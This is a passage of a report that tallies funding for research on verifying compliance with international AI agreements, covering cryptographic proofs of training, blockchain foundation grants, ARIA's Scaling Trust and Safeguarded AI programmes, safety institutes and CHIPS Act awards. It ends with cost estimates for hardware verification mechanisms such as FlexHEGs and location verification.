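| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024 | Google and two universities, as employers |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 2024 | NSF; DARPA; Simons Foundation; IBM; NTT Research; UBRI |
| Shamsabadi, 2024 | Brave, as employer |
| *ExpProof*, 2025 | NSF; DARPA; US Army; US Navy; Simons Foundation |
| *Certified but Private*, 2026 | NSF; DARPA; Wu Tsai Institute at Yale; Fulbright Canada |
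| Liu and Sharma, 2026 | Microsoft Research, where they did the work |

The NSF supported four of the nine works, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, supported three. Four have a company as a sponsor or an author's employer. Only one lists funding from a philanthropist concerned with AI risk. None of the listed funders is a government AI safety institute or a donor to the hardware rounds.

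Most of the NSF awards also came from proposals submitted before AI verification was much of a subject. The agency normally begins an award number with the last two digits of the fiscal year in which it received the proposal. Garg and colleagues, *ExpProof* and *Certified but Private* together list eight numbered NSF research awards, and six of the numbers begin with 18, 19 or 22. A few of those six awards may have started in 2023. Counting only awards made since 2023 would exclude the only recorded support for the paper by Garg and colleagues. Some of the defence money is newer, since the DARPA agreement behind *Certified but Private* appears to date from 2025.

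Adding up the full value of every award would greatly overstate the funding for this research. The Army grant behind *ExpProof* comes from a programme that funds teams from several universities, so counting the full grant as funding for one paper on explanations would be misleading. *ExpProof* and the paper by Srivastava and colleagues also share three funders, so the same grants may have paid for part of both.

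Only the two papers Shavit worked on had AI verification as their purpose. Garg and colleagues later presented their work in a talk called *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, which sorts uses of machine learning by the risk categories of the European Union's AI Act. The grant behind their paper still counts as adjacent because grants are classified by what the money was for.

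Liu and Sharma's system is harder to classify because it comes close to what a verifier would want, but it counts as adjacent. They built it so that scientists could trust one another's published results, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge or copy the deliberately scrambled software that signs the records. That assumption is reasonable for a university laboratory, but a state's engineers might well break the software, and Baker and colleagues treat work that relies on this kind of assumption as ordinary security research.

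In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed research funding from safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA among the field's unmet needs. DARPA was already funding cryptography research whose results a verifier could use, but that funding does not require anyone to make a proof work on a training run as large as those an agreement would cover.

### Why blockchain foundations pay for the same mathematics

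Blockchains are shared ledgers that many computers check. A zero-knowledge proof lets one computer do a calculation and the others check a short certificate instead of repeating it. It can also keep a payment private. The nonprofits that support blockchains have therefore become regular funders of research on proofs.

The Ethereum Foundation awarded $7,385,528.84 in the last quarter of 2025 across 51 grants, including student hackathons and a translation contest. Sixteen were for cryptography and zero-knowledge proofs. The foundation does not give the amount of any single grant. An equal split would put these 16 at about $2.3 million, but the grants probably varied in size, since they funded both a doctoral laboratory in Lausanne and a one-person code review.

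One of the 16 went to Kasra Abbaszadeh, lead author of the 2024 paper on deep neural networks, for a review of the Fiat–Shamir transformation. The transformation is a standard way to turn a proof that needs a back-and-forth between prover and verifier into one the prover can publish once. Proofs of training may depend on it too, but Ethereum needs it for its own transactions, and none of the 16 descriptions mentions AI.

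The organisation behind the Stellar payment network also publishes its research awards without sums. Stellar's *Awarded research grants by quarter* lists an early 2025 grant to Sanjam Garg, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on proofs of training, but it is for private smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). A grant later that year to Michael Walfish of New York University, for "zero-knowledge numerical proofs", is more relevant to AI verification. Training a model involves a huge amount of approximate arithmetic, whereas blockchains mostly handle exact whole numbers, so better proofs for numerical work would help a verifier directly.

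Blockchain cryptographers, like arms-control verifiers, assume that nobody can be trusted, so their research would pass the test Baker and colleagues suggest for distinguishing verification work from ordinary security. It still counts as adjacent to AI verification because of its purpose. The grants require recipients to deliver a safer hash function or a cheaper payment system, whether or not anyone applies the result to AI.

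Blockchain money appears once among the nine works. Srivastava and colleagues thank "UBRI", which is probably the University Blockchain Research Initiative, a programme of the payments company Ripple. They do not say how much it gave.

### What Coefficient Giving accepts

Coefficient Giving is the most likely large funder of compliance research. Its *Request for proposals* on AI governance, published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, invites short expressions of interest in six subject areas. Two clearly have room for verification, though none of the six is named for it. "Technical AI governance" covers compute governance (rules that work through AI chips), security standards and "privacy-preserving transparency mechanisms", a phrase that fairly describes zero-knowledge proofs. "International AI governance" covers cooperation among the leading states. The request also lists the paper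 *Secure, Governable Chips* as an example of research worth funding.

The terms suit policy institutes and universities better than hardware companies. Open Philanthropy expected to fund projects inside for-profit companies only rarely, while most of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 hardware round went to companies. A first grant would usually be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Open Philanthropy preferred to leave smaller grants to other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

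The call gives no total. According to the call, more than 20 other philanthropists might fund strong applications, so some of the resulting grants may appear in their accounts.

The clearest link between Coefficient Giving and a verification paper is the fellowships that Choi and Shavit held. These funded students rather than projects, so they count as general support under the counting rules. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants individually, and sorting them by purpose would probably add more to the record than any other single step. Grants to policy institutes would need the most care because some may be general support, which has to meet a higher standard than project funding under the call.

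### Policy institutes and AVERI

The RAND paper on six layers shows how hard it is to trace funding for policy research. Three of its five authors worked at RAND, one at the University of Bristol and one, Brundage, at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). A full account of who paid for the paper would therefore require financial records from all three organisations. Those records would still omit the time of the 18 experts interviewed for the paper, whose salaries presumably came from elsewhere.

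The totals below exclude AVERI, the organisation whose name best fits the subject. Its name covers evaluation as well as verification, so even a complete figure for its income would have to be divided between the two.

### Large calls that use the word

Three recent programmes are large enough to change any total that includes them.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation created by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, sets out its research priorities in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). One question, on "verification under capability gaps", is which properties of a strong AI system a weaker overseer can reliably check. The overseer might be a person, or a less capable model that judges a debate between two stronger ones. Researchers studying this question start with the real model, but someone verifying an agreement cannot assume they have it.

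The agenda's closest question to compliance is about evaluation design, specifically when developers have a reason to reveal what their models can do. A researcher could write a good verification proposal under that question, and Schmidt Sciences says it welcomes proposals that do not match its questions word for word. Until it awards such a grant, the programme counts as adjacent funding.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a joint funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British research agency ARIA. It offers up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and $300,000 to $1 million for larger ones, over one to two years, with decisions due in autumn 2026. It funds research on how AI agents with different owners interact. Some of this research could help verifiers, particularly work on monitoring large networks of agents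 or on letting agents make enforceable contracts, an idea from ARIA's Scaling Trust programme. But the call concerns rules for software agents and their owners in ordinary transactions, and does not cover checking whether a laboratory or government has kept a promise about how it trains AI.

The sponsors gave no overall budget, so this report records the funding as "adjacent, amount unknown". If one of the projects turns out to concern compliance, the payment date will matter as well as the award size, because Schmidt Sciences funds multi-year work through one-year gifts, with each renewal dependent on progress.

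The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced the largest sum, aiming to give $100 million through 2031 for security and emerging technology. This is on top of $10 million in exploratory grants announced in February 2026 and another $10 million planned for the rest of that year. The money covers biotechnology and quantum computing as well as AI. The priorities are to protect infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, reduce the security risks of new technologies, and support global governance.

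A study of how to verify an AI treaty would fit under global governance, where Hewlett wants to help governments develop "rules, norms, and frameworks". But it does not mention checking whether anyone follows them, and the recipients it named in the announcement, Stanford's Hoover Institution and a security institute at Vanderbilt University, work on many other subjects. The $100 million alone is about 18 times the total of the dedicated hardware grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists since 2024. Including it would overstate funding for verification, because Hewlett intends to spend it on something broader.

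### Between nothing and $20 million

Dedicated funding for proofs of training and compliance research totals zero, counting only money promised to named recipients in published amounts. Funders did pay for the work, but their grants have either another stated purpose or no published amount.

The high total also includes the only dedicated money announced but not awarded, a prize that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's sister company has offered for inspections between AI laboratories.

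| Entry | Published sum | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for laboratory inspections | $5m–$20m, announced | – | $20m |
| Nine works on proofs | None | Not published | Not published |
| Coefficient Giving's project grants | No total in its call | Not counted | Not counted |
| AVERI | – | Not counted | Not counted |
| Ethereum Foundation, one quarter | $7.4m, all subjects | Adjacent | Adjacent |
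| Schmidt Sciences and multi-agent calls | No total | Adjacent | Adjacent |
| Hewlett Foundation | $120m, mostly announced | Adjacent | Adjacent |
| **Total** | | **$0** | **$20m** |

The totals differ only because of one prize that nobody has won yet, and even the highest total is an upper limit. Adding every published sum in the table, regardless of the rules, would give about $147 million, more than four-fifths of it from Hewlett.

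The low total certainly understates what people spent. If each of the nine works took one to three years of a researcher's time, at $100,000 to $200,000 a year with overheads, they would have cost between $0.9 million and $5.4 million together, and the two papers written for AI verification between $0.2 million and $1.2 million. The table excludes these figures because they are guesses about labour, but they suggest that the papers on proofs cost no more than the dedicated hardware grants and perhaps far less.

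One typical first grant from Coefficient Giving for verification would raise the low total to between $200,000 and $4 million. The total would also rise if Ulyssean's tools are software, because the $524,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the company would then belong here instead of in the hardware count.

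## Government programmes and safety institutes

Governments have mostly funded AI verification as a by-product of other research. American science and defence agencies funded several papers on proofs of training as part of their support for cryptography. Larger public programmes since 2024 have similarly put tens of millions of pounds into research that a verifier could use, but very little into verification itself.

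Britain is the best-documented case because its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, publishes its larger contracts and payments every quarter. Its programmes cost £10 million to £100 million each, according to ARIA's *Funding*, and it also gives "opportunity seeds" of up to £500,000 to projects outside those programmes. A programme director leads project selection, so the interests of one or two people can decide whether verification gets any money.

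### A commissioned study of FlexHEGs

ARIA deliberately funded AI verification in one case, when it commissioned a three-part study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) covers the security system and the ways it might come into use, then the options for building it into leading AI chips, and finally its uses in governance. The technical part is written for potential funders and developers of the hardware, so the study could also influence later grants.

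One contract in ARIA's lists is a likely candidate for the price of the study. In October 2024 ARIA (2024) recorded a six-month research contract worth £85,560 with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. ARIA chose the institute, a think tank, without a competition. A six-month contract starting on 24 October 2024 would end in April 2025, the month on the study's first page. The sum is also plausible, since it would pay for roughly seven to ten months of one researcher's time at £100,000 to £150,000 a year with overheads. But the list describes the work only as research and development, so the money may have bought something else. ARIA also lists only contracts above £25,000, so it could have paid other contributors smaller, unlisted sums.

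If the contract did pay for the study, the British government's dedicated spending on verification hardware comes to about $111,000 (at roughly $1.30 to the pound), less than 3% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for FlexHEGs in the same year.

### Scaling Trust and its £49.8 million

Scaling Trust is the ARIA programme that sounds most like AI verification. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, programme director Alex Obadia co-founded Flashbots, which works on the Ethereum blockchain. He is applying the blockchain practice of trusting no one to AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf.

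ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) sets out a scheme for agents that act for different owners. Each agent turns its owner's loose wishes into a precise security policy, and the agents then negotiate a policy that both accept. A component called a security reasoner designs a protocol to enforce it. For example, if a company's agent wants to buy parts from a supplier's agent and neither owner wants to reveal their walk-away price, the protocol might be a cryptographic calculation that shows only whether the two prices overlap. Afterwards each agent gives its owner a short, convincing account of what happened.

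An AI treaty is similar in that two parties who distrust each other need evidence and want to keep their secrets. But the agents make promises about a transaction, and everything that matters to it passes through the protocol. Even a perfect protocol of that kind would not find an undeclared data centre where a state was breaking its promises about what it trains.

ARIA has announced terms for most parts of the programme. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives the contract terms for the "Arena", where agents will compete against one another.

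| Part of Scaling Trust | Announced terms | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source tools | 4–6 teams, £200,000–£2m each | £0.8m–£12m |
| Research centres | 3 centres, about £2m–£3m each | £6m–£9m |
| Exploratory research | 4–12 teams, about £100,000–£300,000 each | £0.4m–£3.6m |
| Arena contract | Up to £10m over three years | £10m |
| Arena prizes | Initial pool | £8m |
| **Total** | | **£25.2m–£42.6m** |

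The remaining £7 million to £25 million presumably covers later calls. ARIA expects to open one in mid-2027 to help companies adopt the tools. It also expects to give the most promising teams more money at about the same time.

ARIA has been slower to commit the money than it planned. It closed applications for tools and research on 24 March 2026 and told applicants that successful teams had to sign by 12 June. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists the contracts above £25,000 that it signed from April to June, and the only one under Scaling Trust is £27,800 for advice on building a community. By October ARIA had named its first teams but had not said how much each would receive.

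### What the Scaling Trust teams are doing

ARIA budgeted £200,000 for about ten preparatory projects (ARIA, 2025) and ran 14 between December 2025 and February 2026. If it kept to the budget, each project received about £14,000 on average. Three of the project leaders, Martin Kleppmann, Davide Crapis and Samuele Marro, went on to lead larger projects in the main programme.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams building tools. None of the project titles mention rules for AI developers, but some of the results could help a verifier.

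| Project | Lead organisation | Possible use in checking AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure | University of Cambridge and SINE Foundation | Perhaps records of who owns which chips |
| Project HAMMER | Multiscalar Intelligence | Unclear |
| Agentic Security Reasoner for Emerging Multi-agent Protocols | University of Edinburgh | Little |
| Manufacturing Grounding for Cyber-Physical Trust | Matta | Little |
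| Dovetail | Institute for Decentralized AI | Little |
| ProtoSage and ProtoBench | RDI Foundation | Finding flaws in a verification protocol |
| Physical Watermarking | University of Cambridge | Telling from outside which policy a robot follows |

Kleppmann's preparatory project was on supply-chain data that outsiders can check cryptographically. AI chips pass through a long supply chain, and records that no single company can secretly alter would help a verifier check that nobody is hiding a large stock of them. Such records are useful only if the data is entered honestly at the start or somebody checks the physical goods.

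Physical Watermarking comes closest in spirit to AI verification. It embeds marks in the movements of robots, and its title describes the aim as certifying their "policy", the software that decides how they act. If it succeeds, an observer could learn something about that software from behaviour alone. An inspector at a data centre has much the same problem of confirming that the model in use is the one the developer declared. But the inspector has less to go on than someone watching a robot move, because an outsider can observe little more of a training run than its heat, power draw and network traffic.

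ARIA also mentions tools such as "TEE sandboxes", which run an agent inside a trusted execution environment. A verifier could use similar software to test a secret model, but it would have to trust the chipmaker. Baker and colleagues would therefore class most such work as ordinary security.

Two other teams work on theory. One is investigating whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself, and the other is studying "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. A verifier could use such a proof to check that an answer is right, but not to establish which model produced it, what data the developer trained that model on or how much computation the training took.

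The two theory teams are far fewer than the three research centres and four to twelve smaller teams in ARIA's call. One of the planned centres would study how agents can trust evidence from the physical world, including tamper-resistant sensors and other secure hardware. This is the part of Scaling Trust closest to verification hardware, but the starting cohort has no research team working on it.

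None of Scaling Trust's £49.8 million is dedicated to verifying AI rules, but by a rough estimate up to £5 million of it, about a tenth, could be usable for that purpose. That counts up to £2 million for the sandboxes, the most readily usable work in progress, and up to £3 million for the centre for physical evidence, if ARIA funds it. The sandbox figure is the upper limit for a tooling project, which costs £200,000 to £2 million under the terms of the call. Including the two theory teams, at up to £3 million each, would raise the total to £11 million, but a verifier would have to do a good deal more research before either team's results helped.

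### The Arena, and a familiar company

ARIA has hired Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design to help build the Arena, which it now expects to open in early 2027 instead of the third quarter of 2026. ARIA describes the Arena as a physical site in Britain where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, operating machines and selling real goods. ARIA will score agents on how well they complete their tasks and whether they keep to their security policies. Some entrants will act as red teams, whose only aim is to make other agents break those policies.

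AI verification badly needs this kind of standing contest, because there is little evidence that a mechanism works if only its designers have tested it. But the Arena tests the wrong kind of attack for this purpose. Its attackers will try to trick software agents into leaking information, while a state cheating on an agreement would drill into a casing, bribe a technician or forge a chip's signing key.

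Amodo also received the largest grant in the 2024 FlexHEG round. ARIA paid the company about £605,000 in four instalments in May and June 2026, but described each only as funding for a research project. The payments may not have been for verification, because ARIA also runs programmes on robots and computing hardware that an engineering firm could serve. Amodo does not appear among the new contracts that ARIA signed that quarter, so the payments probably came under an older agreement. They should be listed as "purpose not published".

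Counting ARIA's overlapping announcements separately can cause larger errors. Safeguarded AI, ARIA's £59 million programme on mathematical proofs of software, and Scaling Trust have a combined budget of £108.8 million. ARIA has also announced a £20 million cybersecurity call, a £10 million rolling call shared by the two programmes, the £10 million Arena contract and the £8 million prize pool, all of which presumably come out of those budgets. If so, counting them as new money would give a total of £156.8 million, which is £48 million too high. ARIA's contribution to the multi-agent call it sponsors with Schmidt Sciences and others may also come out of those budgets.

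### Opportunity seeds for physical evidence

A team with a better tamper-proof casing for AI chips might struggle to get money from Scaling Trust. ARIA (2026) told applicants that a new security method with no use in coordinating agents would fit better in the call for opportunity seeds. That call closed in July 2026 and offered £10,000 to £500,000 per project, with about ten awards expected, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Eligible fields included hardware and silicon security, and one example question asked how a coating could give unforgeable evidence of a break-in through disturbances in its quantum states. A FlexHEG also needs unforgeable evidence of a break-in, though it need not come from quantum states.

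ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* lists eleven projects in Obadia's portfolio. Two develop *physical unclonable functions*, objects whose random fine structure gives each one a fingerprint that not even the manufacturer can copy. One project makes them from quantum dots and the other from random strands of DNA. An inspector could attach such an object to a machine, record its fingerprint and check on the next visit that nobody has replaced it.

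In another project, the company Instruct3D is working on encryption embedded in components to protect supply chains. Living Physics is working on ways to verify remote scientific instruments. Analog sensors in a rival's data centre pose the same problem, since the verifier has to know that a reading came from the real sensor and was not altered on the way.

At £500,000 each, these four projects would have cost at most £2 million, and all eleven at most £5.5 million. No title mentions AI chips or training. Several other projects are about living things, including signatures that persist in a genome as an organism reproduces. These figures leave out a separate portfolio of seeds that ARIA keeps under Nora Ammann, the director of Safeguarded AI.

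ARIA's seed grants could matter more to AI verification than their size suggests, because tamper-evident materials are hard to improve with software alone. A materials scientist who has already made an unclonable coating would need a fairly small grant to try it on the casing of an AI server. However, nobody is required to try this, and a seed grant can last up to three years.

### Safeguarded AI and the rule it might have supported

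ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme deals with *formal verification*, which is different from AI verification. In formal verification, an engineer states mathematically what a program must do and then proves that it does so for every possible input, whereas testing tries only some inputs. Writing such proofs by hand is slow. *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme's aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems.

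Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the programme's original plan in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". If governments had adopted such a rule, they would have needed a way to check that developers in other countries used gatekeepers, which is a problem in compliance verification.

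By 2026 Ammann had judged that a timely international consensus had become less likely, so she redirected the programme towards making society more resilient. Separately, ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models into tools for writing proofs, because AI had progressed faster than expected. That money had never been for international verification.

Two parts of the present programme could still help a verifier. One concerns proofs that one organisation gives another. Ammann points out that the recipient needs good reason to believe a proof describes the system in question and not another. She considers zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing relevant, but thinks they need more work before they suit the programme's problems. A government that receives safety test results for a rival's model needs the same assurance, because the rival might have tested one model and deployed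 another.

The £20 million cybersecurity call could be more useful. ARIA wants to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Other experts will then try to break it. The software on a FlexHEG's secure processor would suit this work because a proof could rule out whole classes of flaws that every chip would share. The proof could not show that an installed chip matches the published design, and it would not protect against someone opening the casing.

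If one blue team chose that software, its award would be about 30 times the size of the contract that may have paid for the FlexHEG study. Teams are free to choose other targets, so the call counts as adjacent. The programme is due to end in 2027 and had committed all its funding for tools by May 2026, so ARIA has limited room to change course.

### Safety institutes

Safety institutes seem to be the public bodies best placed to work on AI verification. They employ technical staff who understand advanced models, and they already test such models for governments.

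The best-documented funding connected to the UK AI Security Institute is the £27 million Alignment Project. It is adjacent to verification research, because a developer can build a controllable model and still break an agreement. CIFAR's four Canadian projects are also adjacent, and would add $660,000 if each has $165,000 for its first year.

A grant list would leave out much of what an institute does, because governments pay institute staff through salaries. A team of five civil servants working on verification would appear only as part of a departmental budget. At £100,000 to £150,000 each, including overheads, the team would cost £500,000 to £750,000 a year, several times the value of the contract for ARIA's one dedicated study. An institute could fill one of the larger gaps in the public record by publishing how much staff time it spends on verification.

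### OBSIDIA and American chip money

The United States provides the clearest example of a large sum that is related to AI verification but does not count as funding for it. In July 2026 the Department of Commerce announced letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductors. OBSIDIA Semiconductors would receive up to $34 million of this. It plans to develop systems that identify counterfeit or malicious components without damaging them, so that buyers of AI hardware can trace where parts came from.

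A treaty inspector would want a similar tool. If two states agreed to put a secure processor beside every AI chip, the inspector would have to confirm that each device matches the agreed design and that nobody has added a component to feed it false information. Cutting open a sample destroys it and leaves the untested devices in doubt, but a non-destructive scan could cover far more of them.

But OBSIDIA's customers face a different adversary from a state inspecting a rival's chips. A company that buys servers typically trusts the designer of the genuine part and worries about the suppliers in between. If the system compares each component with a genuine sample, it could catch a substitute but would miss a weakness that the designer put into every copy. The inspecting state cannot trust the designer, so the project counts as ordinary security until somebody adapts it.

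The department still has to examine the companies and approve final awards, and $34 million is the maximum. It will also take a minority stake in each company, so unlike a philanthropic grant-maker, the government could recover some or all of its money if the companies do well. But a rival government may not want to rely on inspection equipment from a company that Washington partly owns.

The counting rules classify OBSIDIA as "adjacent, up to $34 million, letter of intent", so it adds nothing to dedicated funding or to awards. Adding the full $34 million to the roughly $5.5 million of dedicated philanthropic hardware grants would multiply that total by about seven.

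The other six companies will work on faster or cheaper computing, which is less relevant to verification. The largest letter, up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries, is for putting optical connections directly beside AI processors. This work could affect verification indirectly, because network taps have to work on whatever connections future chips use.

A company that makes verification hardware could try the same route. The department is still taking proposals for research, prototypes and commercial products in microelectronics, though applicants have to show that their work advances the technology in the United States. The smallest of the seven letters, up to $30 million for Aeluma, is more than five times all the dedicated philanthropic funding for hardware, so one successful application could greatly increase the field's funding.

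### The rest of the public ledger

The table below leaves out several American agencies that could be funding verification research. Papers on proofs have acknowledged DARPA, but its cryptography grants are not evidence of whether it funds verification outside cryptography. It is also unclear whether IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services, or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) funds such work. A clause on AI verification in a defence authorisation act is not yet funding, because these acts only permit programmes and separate appropriations acts supply the money.

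| Programme | Published sum | Stage | Part for AI verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, FlexHEG study | Perhaps £85,560 | Awarded | All |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | £49.8m | First teams named, sums not published | None dedicated; perhaps £0.2m–£5m usable |
| ARIA, eleven seeds | £5.5m at most | Teams named, sums not published | None dedicated; up to £2m usable |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | Tools fully funded, applications open | Adjacent, apart from the study |
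| Alignment Project | £27m | Announced | Adjacent |
| CIFAR, four projects | $660,000 | Awarded | Adjacent |
| OBSIDIA | Up to $34m | Letter of intent | Adjacent |
| DARPA, IARPA and NIST | – | – | Not counted |
| EU, China, Singapore, Japan and South Korea | – | – | Not counted |

Spending marked "not counted" could still be above zero. China may well fund this research, since Chinese authors helped write *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* and their employers may have paid some of the cost. A government also has reason to keep the work quiet, because cheaters could use a public list of what it can detect to avoid being caught.

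The dedicated funding in the table is tiny compared with the budgets of the programmes around it. The possible price of the FlexHEG study is less than a thousandth of the combined budget of Scaling Trust and Safeguarded AI. A single £1 million grant would increase Britain's dedicated spending more than tenfold.

### Whether budgets followed the politics of 2026

Three public statements in 2026 might have brought new money: the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier", the voluntary September accord between the White House and six companies, and the agreement between the United States and China to hold a dialogue. None of them can set a budget by itself, so an agency, a legislature or a donor would have to provide one afterwards.

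Under the accord, the companies agreed to hire and pay external auditors. The fees could become the first regular income for anyone who checks AI developers. These auditors monitor the safety of models with the company's permission and can ask for its records, whereas verification research deals with the harder case in which the records may be false.

In Britain, ARIA had six calls open in November 2026, about two months after the September statements. Three were for robotics and one was for an early-warning system in the North Atlantic. The other two were for Safeguarded AI, with the stated purpose of secure software, and Scaling Trust, with the stated purpose of secure dealings between agents. ARIA planned a rolling call across these two programmes before September, so that call is not evidence of a response to the statements.

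New teams may still join Scaling Trust. Innovate UK Business Connect lists 31 October as the deadline for the latest round and 30 November as the date for notifying applicants. A verification team could have applied by presenting its work as a tool for agents, though ARIA expects to make only a few awards this way and may make none in a given round.

Two months is too short a time to judge the governments. In October 2025, ARIA held the workshop that helped shape Scaling Trust. It opened its call in February 2026 and had named its first teams by October 2026. At the same speed, a public programme that began in the week of the September statements would name its first recipients around September 2027.

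## What it would cost to deploy hardware mechanisms

The grants so far have mostly paid for designs and prototypes. Before states could rely on a hardware mechanism, someone would also have to attack it, manufacture it, install it in data centres and keep it running. A simple formula for the cost is:

C = R + T + N × (p + i) + Y × o

R is the cost of research and prototypes, T is the cost of adversarial testing and certification, N is the number of units, p is the price per unit, i is the installation cost per unit, Y is the number of years of operation, and o is the yearly operating cost. R and T are about the same for ten thousand chips as for a million, while most of the other costs grow with the number of chips.

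Baker and colleagues recommend starting with prototypes and pilots, then having world-class teams attack them, and only then manufacturing at scale. Few organisations can do the later stages, and those that can have little time to spare. A flaw found after manufacture is expensive because owners have to fix it in every unit.

Six of the unsolved problems on their list concern chips or devices, not counting the trusted clusters for re-running work. The list gives no costs for them, but one can infer which part of the formula each mainly affects.

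| Unsolved problem | What someone has to produce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design attestation | A way to check a scanned chip against its declared design | Testing |
| Chip security features | Open, heavily vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing | Research |
| Design adoption | Leading AI chips that contain those designs | Redesign, and perhaps replacement of old chips |
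| Network taps | Suitable taps, new or existing | Units |
| Analog sensors | Suitable sensors, new or existing | Units |
| Tamper-proofing | Server casings that resist tampering | Research and units |

### Devices for 100,000 chips

A developer with 100,000 AI chips, eight in each server, would have 12,500 servers. If a verification device costs $1,000 to $10,000 per server, the devices would cost $12.5 million to $125 million, excluding research, testing, installation and operation. The price range is an assumption, so it is worth comparing with what owners might accept.

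In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the technical part of the study that ARIA commissioned, Petrie and Aarne (2025) make a rough guess that data centre operators would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if senior decision-makers backed it. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100 chip, so the eight chips in a server cost $240,000. As shares of that amount, the three limits are $2,400 to $4,800, $12,000 and $48,000 per server. A $10,000 device would therefore probably need a legal requirement behind it. The limits would be higher if they also counted buildings, power and networking.

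| Chips | Servers | At $1,000 per server | At $10,000 per server | At $48,000 per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,250 | $1.25m | $12.5m | $60m |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | $12.5m | $125m | $600m |
| 1 million | 125,000 | $125m | $1.25bn | $6bn |
| 4 million | 500,000 | $500m | $5bn | $24bn |

The cost depends on the number of devices per chip as well as the price of each device. Baker and colleagues think a verifier who wants small error margins may need one tap or sensor for every chip, which would raise the cost for 100,000 chips to between $100 million and $1 billion. Nvidia's newer racks hold 72 chips in trays of four, so one device per tray would cost $25 million to $250 million. One device per rack would cost $1.4 million to $14 million, but it would capture less of what the chips are doing.

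### Location verification

Location verification may need no new device, since the chip itself signs the timed replies to "landmark" servers at known locations. Scher and Thiergart saw no major technical hurdle and estimated it would take two to four years to design and implement. A prototype exists, but Longview Philanthropy wanted a version that works across whole data centres.

None of these sources gives a cost, so the figures here are estimates. The main running cost is the landmark servers. A landmark with a range of 500 kilometres covers about 785,000 square kilometres, or about 1/190 of the Earth's land area. Coverage areas have to overlap, but most land has no AI data centres, so 50 to 200 landmarks seems reasonable. At $5,000 to $20,000 a year for each secured server, they would cost $250,000 to $4 million a year.

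Development might take 10 to 20 person-years. At $250,000 to $350,000 a year, the salary range in the engineering advertisement mentioned earlier, that comes to $2.5 million to $7 million. Testing could cost another $1 million to $5 million, and updating 12,500 servers at $50 to $200 each would cost $0.6 million to $2.5 million. The total over five years is about $5 million to $35 million. A fleet ten times larger would add at most about $23 million, because all the chips can share the same landmarks.

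This estimate assumes that nobody can steal the keys the chips use to sign their replies. Scher and Thiergart were unsure whether current chips protect those keys against physical attack. If they do not, owners would need tamper-resistant casings or new chips, and this option would no longer be cheap.

### FlexHEG processors and casings

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major effort outside the chip companies would cost $10 million to $100 million and could produce a working FlexHEG for leading AI chips. They divide the work into four projects:

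| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident casing | 2–10 |
| Secure processor | 12–44 |
| Reliable record of the computation | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of the rules | 14 or more |
| **Total** | **52–92 or more** |

At the same salaries, the labour would cost about $13 million to $32 million. That is well within the published range, which also has to cover equipment, overheads, trial manufacture and integration. Scher and Thiergart estimated more loosely that the main FlexHEG design would need fewer than 200 experts working for a year, which would cost at most $50 million to $70 million in salaries.

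Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the secure processor on the network card, which connects a server's AI chips to the rest of the cluster. Data passing between servers goes through this card, and data centre owners can buy it separately from the chips. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia's racks. Replacing the small module that manages the server would be easier, but that module is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

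The hardest software problem is recording the computation. In the proposed design, the server declares each operation as it happens, including which data it reads and where it puts the results. The secure processor recomputes a random sample and checks the declarations against the network traffic it monitors. Another program then uses the records from many processors to calculate, for example, how many operations it took to produce a model. The secure processor need not be powerful. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be able to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip.

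The casing is hard to design because some chips produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, which it has to let out without giving an attacker a way in. Manufacturers have protected small cryptographic devices with tamper-responsive casings for decades, but according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), adapting such defences to AI chips may take substantial work. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to let heat through, such as blowing air through metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, or running a closed loop of coolant that passes its heat to a second loop at the casing wall.

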